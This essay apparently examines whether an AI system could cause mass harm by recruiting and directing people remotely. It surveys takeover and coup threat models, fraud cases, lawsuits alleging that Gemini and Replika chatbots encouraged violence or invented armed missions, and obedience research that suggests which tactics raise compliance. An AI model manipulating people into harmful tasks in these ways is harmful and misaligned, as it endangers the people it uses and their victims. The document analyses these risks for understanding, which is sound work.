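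In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products, first among early adopters and then more widely as people adapt to them. He stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product, and warns that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. Likewise, a high score on a persuasion test would not show that a system could carry out a harmful plan by recruiting, paying and supervising strangers for months without a serious mistake.

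In comments under his essay, Lee described how this resistance might work in practice. He considered Karnofsky's idea that AI systems might develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation, and supposed that the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He argued that in almost any developed country it would still need a permit for a large factory, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would work out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government. On a remote island the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world might make many small arms, but Lee thought a global war would also need heavier equipment and larger sites.

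This is a strong argument against a robot army, but it weakens as the plan gets smaller, because a plan that uses no factory needs no factory permit. One reader pointed out that he could earn money at a remote job today and use it to hire people in cities he will never visit. Another described an Amazon warehouse controlled by a hostile AI. The staff already pick and pack items as the software directs, so they might not notice. In his view, the AI would need control of systems that millions of people already trust, rather than loyal conspirators. Someone replied that traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones are a long way from taking over the world. That is true, but they are closer to a disaster that kills some people.

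Slow adoption of AI gives banks, marketplaces and regulators time to learn what misuse looks like, which would help against small plots as well as large ones. But the tools a planner would use to reach people, such as email, online payment and paid odd jobs, have been common for years. A criminal or an AI system can use them before most companies have worked out what to do with AI. And as more workplaces give instructions through software, an instruction from a machine will seem less strange to the person who receives it.

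### When people refuse

Large wrongs have often needed many people to go along with them. Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and sometimes the soldiers and officials refuse. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of right-wing officers took control of Berlin. Civil servants would not work for him, a general strike shut down the city, and his government collapsed after four days.

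A single person can also be a safeguard. In *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre describes how a satellite system reported incoming American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, in 1983. Ground radars detected nothing, and Petrov put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, and the report was a false alarm caused by sunlight on the tops of clouds. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have followed its programming without understanding the consequences.

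Nobody had ordered Petrov to fire anything, so he was distrusting an alarm more than disobeying an order. But he knew what the alarm was for and what might follow if he passed it on, and he had a second source of evidence to check it against. Berlin's civil servants likewise knew who was giving the orders and that he had no right to give them. People who carry out a plan unwittingly have none of this information, so a woman who believes she is filming a prank, or a driver delivering a sealed box, sees no reason to refuse.

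People's refusal to cooperate protects better against a seizure of power than against a single attack. Someone who wants to rule a country eventually has to tell people so, and they can then decide whether to obey. A planner who only wants to cause a disaster never has to tell anyone, so refusal can stop the plan only if someone helping to carry it out happens to notice something suspicious early enough.

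Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing in 2025 about AI-enabled coups, fear that the check people provide could disappear even where they would see what was happening. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that wants power no longer needs their consent. AI systems could in principle refuse too, as developers already train them to do with some requests. But what they refused would depend on whoever controlled their training, and in a coup that might be the person giving the orders.

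## The case that criminals and misleading chatbots are the nearer danger

Fraudsters and gang leaders, like coup plotters, could use AI to get other people to act for them. They already direct strangers from a distance, and AI can make that cheaper. A chatbot can also send a user on a dangerous errand that nobody planned. People who take the third view of the risk think these dangers deserve more attention than an AI system with a harmful plan of its own, because the harm has already begun. They can cite crime statistics and court records, although one of their most striking cases has so far only been alleged.

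### The handler's time

A handler is whoever recruits people for a plan and manages them until they have done their part. Recruiting and managing people is slow, as it was in Kuala Lumpur.

Refusals take time as well. If each approach takes *a* minutes, a share *p* of people agree, and managing each person who agrees takes *m* minutes, the handler spends *a*/*p* + *m* minutes per executor. With ten minutes per approach, one acceptance in a hundred and three hours of management, each executor takes about 20 hours, nearly 17 of them spent finding someone who agrees. A handler working 40 hours a week could take on two people. If software did the approaching, the same handler could manage about 13. The inputs are invented, but the formula shows why a low compliance rate protects people less when refusals take almost none of the planner's time.

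According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour. The scammer contacts a target by text message or on a dating app, moves the conversation to a messaging platform, and shows the target fake profits to encourage larger payments. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees. Someone has to keep the conversation going throughout, which may be one reason these groups need so many workers. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025.

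Automated conversation can replace part of this labour. The FBI says investment scammers already use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. Researchers have also begun to test whether AI can run such a scam from the first message to the request for money. Translation gives handlers more people to approach, since a handler who speaks only English can now recruit a teenager in Sweden in passable Swedish.

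Voice cloning, which copies a particular person's voice from recordings, also saves criminals the weeks a stranger may need to win somebody's trust. A caller who sounds like the victim's grandson has that trust from the start. The FBI counted more than $5 million in reported losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble.

The human handler still has to collect the money and make it hard to trace, and a recruit who panics halfway through may need more careful treatment than a chatbot can give. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that AI agents could soon take over much of this work too. In one of his scenarios, a person tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people through online marketplaces to do the physical parts. The criminal would still plan the crime but would no longer need to speak to the people hired.

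### The Arup video call

In early 2024, fraudsters used fabricated video to rob Arup, a British engineering firm. Someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain messaged an employee in the Hong Kong office to ask for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made a series of transfers to accounts the fraudsters had chosen, and discovered the deception only after checking with head office.

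The employee carried out the fraud unknowingly, and the planners were human. Their fake call let them pose as someone with authority over the employee. It did not save them time by reaching more people, since they aimed it at one person and must have prepared it with some care. Arup had already hired and trained the employee to move money, so the fraudsters needed only a believable order that seemed to come from the right person.

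The first message had not convinced its recipient, as Hugo Mercier's idea of open vigilance would predict. The call succeeded because seeing and hearing several colleagues at once was good evidence until people could fake it. Calling head office on a known number would have been a better check, and companies can require this before large payments. The protection Mercier describes therefore depends partly on people learning which kinds of evidence are no longer reliable.

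### Business email fraud and the share that involves AI

Arup's loss came from a variant of what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and gets an employee to send money. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Losses the year before were $2.7 billion, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). These figures cover only losses reported to one American agency, so the worldwide total must be higher.

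Very few of the complaints mention AI:

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Complaints citing AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

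AI appears in about 0.6% of complaints about business email fraud and accounts for 1% of the losses. In investment fraud, it appears in 6% of complaints and accounts for 7% of the losses.

The FBI infers from the gap between AI-linked and total investment losses that many victims do not realise how much AI is involved. That is plausible, because someone who receives a polished email cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the gap would be the same if most scammers had not used AI. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI for scams that did not involve it.

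The figures are good evidence that people at a distance can get employees and investors to hand over very large sums, but much weaker evidence that AI is the reason. AI may have contributed to the rise in business email losses since 2024, but these counts don't separate its effect from other causes.

### Violence ordered through an app

Remote handlers can also order physical attacks. Police use the term "violence as a service" for the trade in which someone pays a criminal supplier to have another person threatened, beaten or killed. Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, writes that the attackers are often young people recruited and instructed online, which reduces the risk to the criminal networks and helps shield them from the police. In April 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a Swedish-led task force called GRIMM to combat the trade.

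In its first year the task force made 280 arrests, according to ABC News' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026), and identified more than 1,400 people with links to the violence-for-hire trade (Euronews, 2026). By then 11 European countries were taking part. The jobs range from assault to murder. The task force says criminals also seek out young people for drug trafficking, cyberattacks and online fraud, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*.

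This is closer than fraud to the harm feared by people who think an AI needs no body to do damage. A planner can use a messaging app and a payment to have somebody shot in another country without ever meeting the attacker. That is a much bigger request to make of a stranger than the cat-carrier task in MIRI's reply to Cegłowski.

But most of these recruits know they are taking part in a crime. A teenager who accepts money to shoot at a house knows that is illegal, even if he has no idea who ordered the shooting or why. The trade therefore shows that remote handlers can find willing attackers, which is relevant to the compliance premise, but it is little evidence that they can hide a plan's purpose. Criminals also built the trade with ordinary social media and human recruiters. If recruiting takes up much of their time, automated conversation could let one recruiter approach many more teenagers.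 It would also leave more messages for the police to find, and the arrests suggest that the police do find some.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

This view also concerns chatbots that mislead their own users. On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, who was 36 and lived in Jupiter, Florida. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* describes a 42-page complaint filed in federal court in northern California. No court has established the family's allegations.

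According to the complaint, Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. His family says the chatbot's tone changed after he started using its voice version, Gemini Live. It allegedly took on a persona he had not asked for, called him its husband and talked as though it could influence real-world events. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the allegation that by late September he was carrying out "missions" to free the chatbot, which he regarded as his wife.

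The complaint says that on 29 September he took knives and tactical gear to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. Gemini had allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. No truck came. Other assignments followed over the next few days, and he died by suicide on 2 October.

Google said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. In *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*, O'Brien (2026) also quotes the company as saying that its models generally do well in such conversations but "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that it was unclear whether anyone at Google had been alerted to the most alarming exchanges.

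Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. Peter Beck, who covered it for the newsletter Court Watch in spring 2026, writes that Google again relied on the hotline referrals. Google also said that when Gemini tried to end one conversation over concerns for Gavalas's safety, he replied that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v. Google LLC* lists a first case management conference for 2 June.

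If the allegations are true, nobody wanted the attack. Google had no reason to want it, and Gavalas believed he was rescuing someone. Yet the instructions had much of what a planner would supply, including a place, a target and a reason. The missing truck might have exposed the story as false, but Beck reports the allegation that when Gavalas mentioned it, Gemini made it part of the story by telling him that the Department of Homeland Security had spotted him and that he should abort.

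According to the complaint, Gavalas went to the airport area armed and did not refuse the mission, and people nearby were protected because the truck did not exist. A chatbot that invents a mission will usually get such facts wrong, so many missions of this kind would fail for the same reason. But an invented story can include a real address, and if someone had happened to drive up in a truck that Gavalas mistook for the invented one, that driver would have been in danger whatever the chatbot knew about the world.

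### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

A British case has a fuller public record, because a judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence. On the morning of Christmas Day 2021, a police officer saw a man in a metal mask walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle and asked if he could help. The man, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, said he was there to kill the Queen. He was holding a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off, and dropped it when the officer told him to.

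Chail had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 22 December he asked if he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it assured him that he could. Prosecutors quoted further replies in court. The Journal reports that when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai replied that this was "very wise" and that it thought he could do it.

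The dates make it hard to blame the chatbot for the idea. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, accepted that Chail formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He applied to the Ministry of Defence Police that March, partly to get close to the royal family. By September he was searching online for the royal Christmas at Sandringham. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

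Hilliard found that by Christmas Day Chail was psychotic and believed he could reach an angel through the chatbot. The psychosis could have begun in September at the earliest, so his plan to kill the Queen predated both the illness and Sarai. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and five more years on licence.

A psychiatrist who treated him said that, as a lonely, depressed and suicidal man, he would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Krook says the judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but the sentencing remarks contain no such finding. Krook also wrongly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace.

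Hilliard did accept that the chatbot affected how the day ended. On 11 December, when Chail said he would probably die carrying out his plan, Sarai had answered that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. Unlike a human accomplice who wanted the Queen dead, the chatbot seems to have had no settled aim. It reassured him about his timing but also, by his own account, gave him a reason to stop.

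### Whether illness or prior intent explains these cases

Critics can say that disturbed people have always found something to encourage them, and that chatbots are only the latest thing to blame. This objection is strong in the Chail case, because he had the plan, the grievance and the weapon before he got the app.

It is weaker against the Gavalas case, if the complaint is accurate, because the airport mission grew out of the conversations. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* says he had no documented history of mental health problems. That doesn't prove he was well, since many ill people have never seen a doctor about it, and Edelson says he was going through a divorce and had turned to Gemini for comfort. But a man in distress who wants to talk about video games is very different from a man who has a crossbow and a target.

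Illness and a chatbot's influence can also both be causes. If a vulnerable person acts only because a chatbot keeps agreeing with him, the harm might have been prevented by treating his illness or by a chatbot that disagreed. The chatbot's replies matter more because so many people use it. If, hypothetically, a chatbot with 100 million users led one in a million of them to attempt violence, that would be 100 people. Nobody has measured the real rate.

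Court cases cannot show how chatbots affect violence overall, because families sue after a death but no lawsuit records the times a chatbot talks a user out of an attack. O'Brien describes another suit in which the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT fed her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her. He also reports that OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account in 2025 over violent activity and considered telling the police. The user got around the ban with a second account and killed eight people the following February. That case shows that people reveal violent intentions to chatbots, but these facts do not show that the chatbot caused those intentions. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use such systems, and even then a small effect would be hard to detect because violence is rare.

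### Whether cheaper fraud leads anywhere worse

The other main objection is that none of these harms is a catastrophe. The twenty billion dollars in reported losses caused a great deal of misery, and a contract killing is a murder, but neither resembles an attack that kills thousands. Scammers can also fail often and carry on. A scammer who writes to 10,000 people can ignore the 9,990 who delete the message, and usually loses little more than an account if some of them report it, whereas a single report could ruin a plan for one large attack. Success at fraud is therefore poor evidence that the same methods would work for a plan that must stay secret for months.

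One reply is that small harms add up. Another is that criminals who learn to manage strangers through software will have solved a problem that anyone planning a larger attack would also face. That planner might be a person with a grievance, as Bengio fears, or an AI system. If cheap automated handling works for a person, it could work for an AI system too, and in that respect the evidence for the nearer danger also supports the more distant one.

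The more distant danger may still deserve to come first. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people means an expected 100 deaths a year, which could exceed the toll from many smaller crimes that happen every week, though nobody knows whether 1% is close to the true figure. The nearer danger is easier to study because people can count cases, try a remedy and see whether the number falls. Some remedies, such as checking a caller's identity before acting, would help whether the planner is a person or an AI.

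The acts also differ. Arup's employee moved money, which was an ordinary part of the job, and the order was unusual mainly for its size and secrecy. Someone ordered to open a valve or carry a sealed container into a building would have more reason to hesitate, even if the voice on the phone sounded familiar.

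## How far people follow instructions from a distance or from a machine

Psychologists have measured that kind of hesitation since the early 1960s. In the usual experiment, an authority figure tells volunteers to do something harmful, and the researchers count how many obey. Other researchers have had the authority give instructions by telephone, replaced the authority with a robot, or offered people a few cents for an odd job. Compliance rates in these studies range from one in ten to more than nine in ten, so the conditions behind the high and low rates are more useful than any single figure, especially for judging whether people would follow instructions from an AI that can never be in the room.

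### Milgram's shock machine

In 1961 the psychologist Stanley Milgram began recruiting people from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he told them was a study of memory at Yale University. Each volunteer became a "teacher", who was told to read out word pairs and give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every mistake. The shock generator had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" (Milgram, 1963). The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the teacher had felt a real one of 45 volts. The teacher could hear the learner grunt at 75 volts, demand to be let out at 150 and scream at 285 before he went silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in the room told him to go on.

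The psychiatrists Milgram consulted beforehand expected about one person in a thousand to reach the last switch. In the basic version, 25 of 40 volunteers did, as Milgram reported in *The Perils of Obedience*. When he let 40 other people choose the shocks themselves, they averaged less than 60 volts, and 38 never went past the learner's first loud protest at 150 volts. Most of the obedient volunteers probably gave the stronger shocks because the experimenter told them to, not because they wanted to hurt anyone.

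These figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, point out that many volunteers seem to have doubted the set-up, and that on tape recordings the experimenter often goes beyond his script to press people to continue. Perry had earlier gone through Milgram's records and concluded that only half of the volunteers fully believed the experiment was real, and that about two-thirds of those who believed it disobeyed. If she is right, roughly a third of the people who thought they were hurting someone obeyed to the end, compared with 44% of all volunteers in the 21 versions of the experiment that Haslam and colleagues pooled. Her critics reply that similar experiments in many countries have mostly had similar results. That answers her only in part, because volunteers elsewhere may have had the same doubts.

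### Orders by telephone and a smaller part

In one version, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. Only 9 of 40 people obeyed to the end. Some of those who continued kept giving the lowest shock while telling him they were raising the voltage. When he came back into the room, people who had just refused him by phone often obeyed again. An AI without a body would have to send someone to do this.

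Milgram also tried leaving recorded instructions behind, and 15 of 40 people obeyed. With groups this small, the difference from the 9 who obeyed a live voice could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that a recording works better.

In another version, the experimenter stayed in the room but the volunteer had less to do. The volunteer read out the word pairs while one of Milgram's helpers, posing as another volunteer, pressed the switches. Thirty-seven of the 40 volunteers stayed to the end. None of the ten psychology textbooks that Haslam and colleagues checked mentioned this version, though it had the highest compliance rate of the 21 versions they pooled.

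The two results have opposite implications for a remote planner. A planner that works through a screen or a telephone is always at a distance, which cut obedience by almost two-thirds in Milgram's laboratory. But it can often make each person's part small and indirect, and a small part raised obedience by half. Milgram never combined the two conditions, so we cannot tell from his data how a person would respond to a minor task assigned by phone.

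The analysis by Haslam and colleagues can be used to make a rough guess at how many people would fully obey a distant experimenter if they had only an indirect role. Holding other features constant, they estimated that an indirect role multiplied the odds of full obedience by about nine, and that distance from the experimenter cut them to about a third. Milgram's basic version had odds of 25 to 15, so applying both factors gives odds of about five to one, or 83% obedience. The same calculation with the raw counts gives 68%. Both figures are above the basic version's 62.5%, which suggests that an indirect role might more than make up for the distance. But only one group of 40 people ever had the indirect role, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two effects could cancel out.

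In the experiment where 37 of 40 participants continued to the end, Milgram had hired someone else to press the switches. A real planner would still have to find a person for that job, or design a plan in which nobody's task looks like directly harming someone.

Other versions show what made people stop. When the learner was out of sight and did not cry out, 26 of 40 teachers went to 450 volts, but only 12 of 40 did so when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. When the learner was the teacher's own friend or relative, 3 of 20 went that far. Refusal by fellow volunteers had an even larger effect, and only 4 of 40 people continued after two other "teachers" refused to go on. Scientific American concludes that the experiments are as much about disobedience as obedience.

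People also stopped when the orders conflicted. In one version, two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts about whether to continue, and 18 of 20 volunteers stopped at that point. An AI planner could lose the people carrying out its plan in the same way if it forgot what it had told them the day before and contradicted it, or if several copies of it gave different answers.

### Why they obeyed

Milgram thought that obedient people enter what he called an agentic state, in which they see themselves as the instrument of another person's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Fred Prozi, one of his volunteers, fits this description well. He protested that the learner was hollering and kept asking who would take responsibility if something happened to the learner. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts.

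The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher prefer an explanation they call engaged followership, in which people carry on because they identify with the experimenter and believe in the research. *Shock Treatment* sets out part of the case against the agentic state. Milgram had compared his volunteers to Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the extermination camps. Hannah Arendt had portrayed Eichmann as an uninspired bureaucrat, but later historical work suggests that he and others like him knew what they were doing, believed in it and showed initiative.

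Milgram's transcripts also contain support for this view. Morris Braverman, a social worker, could not stop laughing from nerves as he gave the last shocks. Afterwards he explained that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". A year later he was appalled that he had gone on believing in the value of a memory experiment while hurting a man who could not defend himself.

The dispute matters for an AI that has no body. If people obey because an authority in front of them takes the responsibility away, it will be hard for an AI to do the same through a chat window. If they obey because they believe in the project, a written account of a worthwhile project could do much to persuade them, and someone who carries out a task because they believe in its false purpose is close to the kind of follower Haslam and Reicher describe. The telephone result fits both explanations, since an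 absent experimenter has less authority and his project is easier to forget.

Belief in a project may not be enough without clear orders. Haslam and colleagues found that explicit directions from the experimenter made more difference than anything else they examined. Of the 40 people who chose the shocks themselves, only one reached 450 volts. When three "teachers" set the level together and two of them kept pushing for higher shocks, 7 of 40 volunteers reached it. This fits poorly with engaged followership, though its supporters could answer that the research did not seem to require severe shocks once the volunteers could choose. For a planner, hints would achieve little, while explicit orders would leave the executor with evidence to show the police.

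Another common explanation is that people obey because the demands grow in small steps. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews, among other theories, the idea that people tend to continue an activity they have begun. In Milgram's experiment each shock was 15 volts stronger than the one before, so a teacher who stopped at 300 volts would have had to explain to himself why 285 had been acceptable. The rehearsed pranks before Kim Jong-nam's killing followed a similar pattern, if the women's account is true. The explanation is plausible, but Milgram never tested whether larger steps would have made more people refuse, because every version of the experiment used the same switches.

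### Telephone orders at work

Nurses, cashiers and warehouse staff, unlike laboratory volunteers, take instructions by telephone every day. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested how nurses in a working hospital would respond to such an instruction. A man they had never met rang the ward, gave a doctor's name and asked the nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, promising to sign for it later. Hofling had made up the drug and put a bottle of it in the cabinet. It was not on the hospital's approved list, the dose was too high, and the rules forbade nurses to give it on such an order. Of the 22 nurses, 21 would have given the drug.

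The order came by telephone from a stranger, as it would from a remote planner, yet the compliance rate was about four times as high as in Milgram's telephone version. The most likely reason is that the call was ordinary. Doctors did phone wards with orders, giving drugs was part of the nurses' job, and no patient was screaming. Milgram's volunteers had no such routine, and the learner repeatedly gave them reasons to stop. Distance may therefore matter much less where people already expect remote instructions. There was also a rule against the order, but it made almost no difference.

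Hofling's nurses had never heard of the drug, so they had little chance to know better. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew, and allowed them to talk to colleagues. Most refused to give the overdose. But the researchers changed two things at once, and nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors in the decade between the studies, so we cannot tell which change made the difference.

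Hoax calls to American restaurants, which went on until 2004, show that a voice on the phone is sometimes enough to make people harm someone. The caller said he was a police officer, accused a young employee of theft and talked managers into detaining and strip-searching her. The managers knew what they were doing to the employee but believed they were helping an investigation, which makes them executors with a false purpose. They were in the same room as the victim, and distress like hers stopped many of Milgram's volunteers.

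These calls are good evidence that a stranger on the telephone can get some people to do serious harm in person. They are a poor guide to how many people would do it, because managers who hung up had no crime to report, so the known cases are mostly the ones that worked. The calls also depended on the authority of the police, so a planner who could not claim similar authority would probably do worse.

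### Orders from a machine

People might treat an instruction differently because it comes from a machine, whatever the distance. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) compared a humanoid robot with a human as the supervisor of tedious work, and found that 63% of people obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. Poor work might matter more to a planner than the lower rate of obedience, because the planner can replace someone who refuses but may not find out in time that someone has done the job badly.

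*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would give shocks on a robot's orders. Twenty people took instructions from a professor and twenty from the robot. Obedience was very high in both groups, with no apparent difference between them.

The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference. If 18 of the 20 people had obeyed the professor, for example, the robot's result would have counted as different by the usual statistical standard only if 11 or fewer had obeyed it. The shocks also stopped early. *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* notes that ethical concerns prevent a full repeat of Milgram's work, and Science in Poland reports that researchers may now go no further than 150 volts, the tenth switch, where Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out. The newer studies therefore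 count people as obedient even if they would have refused a few switches later, so these studies' obedience rates are not comparable with Milgram's.

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm and had a robot point the way out. People followed it, including people who had just watched the same robot lose its way. The result has become a standard example of too much trust in machines, although someone in a smoky building could reasonably suppose that an emergency robot knew the exits. People followed the robot to stay safe, and nobody had to harm anyone else. The robot was also physically present, as in the Polish experiments. An AI system that can only send messages lacks that advantage, and the telephone version of Milgram's experiment suggests the advantage could be large.

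Studies of advice and instructions without a robot give mixed results. Lanz and colleagues found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Leib and colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported, so they could profit from lying without being caught. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, and advice they knew came from an AI system worked about as well as advice from a person. These results may be compatible, because Leib's advice encouraged people to do something that already benefited them, whereas a supervisor's instruction asks them to do something for somebody else.

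Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether a machine could shift moral judgements. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas in which one person might die to save several. A control group answered alone. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six other people, all working for the researchers, who gave the same unpopular answers on the 12 dilemmas that counted. Two further groups heard the unpopular answers from what they believed was an AI system, which also gave one of these groups a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

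The AI system that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and clearly more than the one that only gave answers. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the human majority scored 1.12, the AI system with reasons 1.23 and the one without reasons 1.56. This suggests that an AI planner would do better to explain itself than to rely on people's respect for computers. But the index is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues say its reference answers came from the control group, yet they treat closeness to those answers as conformity with an AI system that was supposed to contradict that group. The "AI system" was also really a person playing recordings in a robotic voice. And the participants only had to say what would be right in an imaginary case, not act on it.

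People therefore seem to obey machines too, though usually a little less than they obey humans. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most here, in which an AI system with no body asks a stranger to do something harmful over several days.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

Someone without authority can get people to follow instructions if the job is easy enough. In September 2010, for the study *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's task marketplace, the chance to "get paid to do nothing". The workers had to download a program and leave it running for an hour, and the researchers did not tell them what it did. The program was harmless, but the workers had no way of knowing that, and a criminal could have used the same offer to take over their computers and attack other people's.

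The pay started at one cent and rose each week. At one cent, 64 of the 291 people who viewed the task ran the program, or 22%. The rate stayed about the same at five and ten cents, then reached 36% at 50 cents and 43% at a dollar. Raising the pay from one cent to a dollar almost doubled the share of viewers who ran the program and brought nearly four times as many people to view the task.

People also did the job better when they were paid more. At one cent, 59% of those who ran the program kept it going for the full hour, and nearly half of the completion codes people submitted to claim payment were false. At a dollar, 82% kept it going for the full hour and 15% of the codes were false. Some people pretended to comply, as some of Milgram's participants did when he gave orders by telephone. Christin and colleagues could catch many of them because the program reported back. A planner who pays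 for a physical job would need some other proof that the worker had done it.

Knowing the risk did not protect people much. In a survey afterwards, about 70% of the respondents understood that running unknown programs was dangerous. People paid 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher, on average, than people paid less, and more of them had up-to-date versions of Windows. The higher payments seem to have persuaded people who were usually more careful to run the program despite the risk. Half of the participants saw a standard Windows warning that asked for permission before the program could run, but it had no measurable effect. Only 17 of the 965 people who ran the program did so inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits the damage a program can do, and some of them may have done so for reasons other than safety.

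Some workers did check the offer on forums where they warned one another about bad employers. They rated the task as legitimate because the pay arrived on time and their antivirus software had not flagged anything. Consulting other people only helps if they know what to look for, and a dishonest employer could have passed both of these tests.

An obvious weakness of the study is that everyone had to click through a research consent form that mentioned a project at "CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University), and a worker might sensibly have trusted a university. The researchers answer that the project was fictitious, that the program came from an unrelated website, and that anybody could have copied the form. This is fair, but they still measured how well a plausible research project works as a cover story when combined with pay. They also counted only people who had opened the task, on a site where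 people go to do odd jobs for strangers. A smaller share of people would surely comply if the request were sent to random members of the public.

### The rates compared

The table lists the available compliance rates. They come from very different tasks, and those from smaller samples are imprecise. For example, a result of 22.5% in a sample of 40 people is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 38%.

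| Who gave the instruction | What people did | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram's experimenter, in the room | Gave shocks up to 450 volts | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Milgram's experimenter, by telephone | Gave shocks up to 450 volts | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Milgram's experimenter, by recording | Gave shocks up to 450 volts | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Milgram's experimenter, in the room | Read out words while another person gave the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
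| Milgram's experimenter, after two others had refused | Gave shocks up to 450 volts | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Unknown doctor, by telephone (Hofling) | Were ready to give an overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Human supervisor | Did tedious work | 75% |
| Robot supervisor | Did tedious work | 63% |
| Anonymous client paying $0.01 | Ran an unknown program | 64 of 291 (22%) |
| Anonymous client paying $1.00 | Ran an unknown program | 474 of 1,105 (43%) |

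Both rates above 90% come from situations where the person's task looked like normal work. The nurse was giving a drug and the volunteer was reading a list. Giving people a plausible role like this appears to help a planner most, and it can make up for distance. It also seems to help if the person is alone, since Milgram's volunteers obeyed less often when they saw two others refuse. People are much less likely to comply when they can see the harm. Expertise probably also reduces compliance, since the nurses who knew the drug mostly refused, but some workers who knew about computer security still complied for a small payment.

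### Outside the laboratory

Milgram's volunteers had good reason to trust the experimenter. People learn that experts are usually right when they say something is safe, and a university would be unlikely to let a volunteer electrocute a man. The shocks were in fact fake. An anonymous client cannot count on all of that trust, but may not need it. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people still obeyed, and Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting after accounting for other factors.

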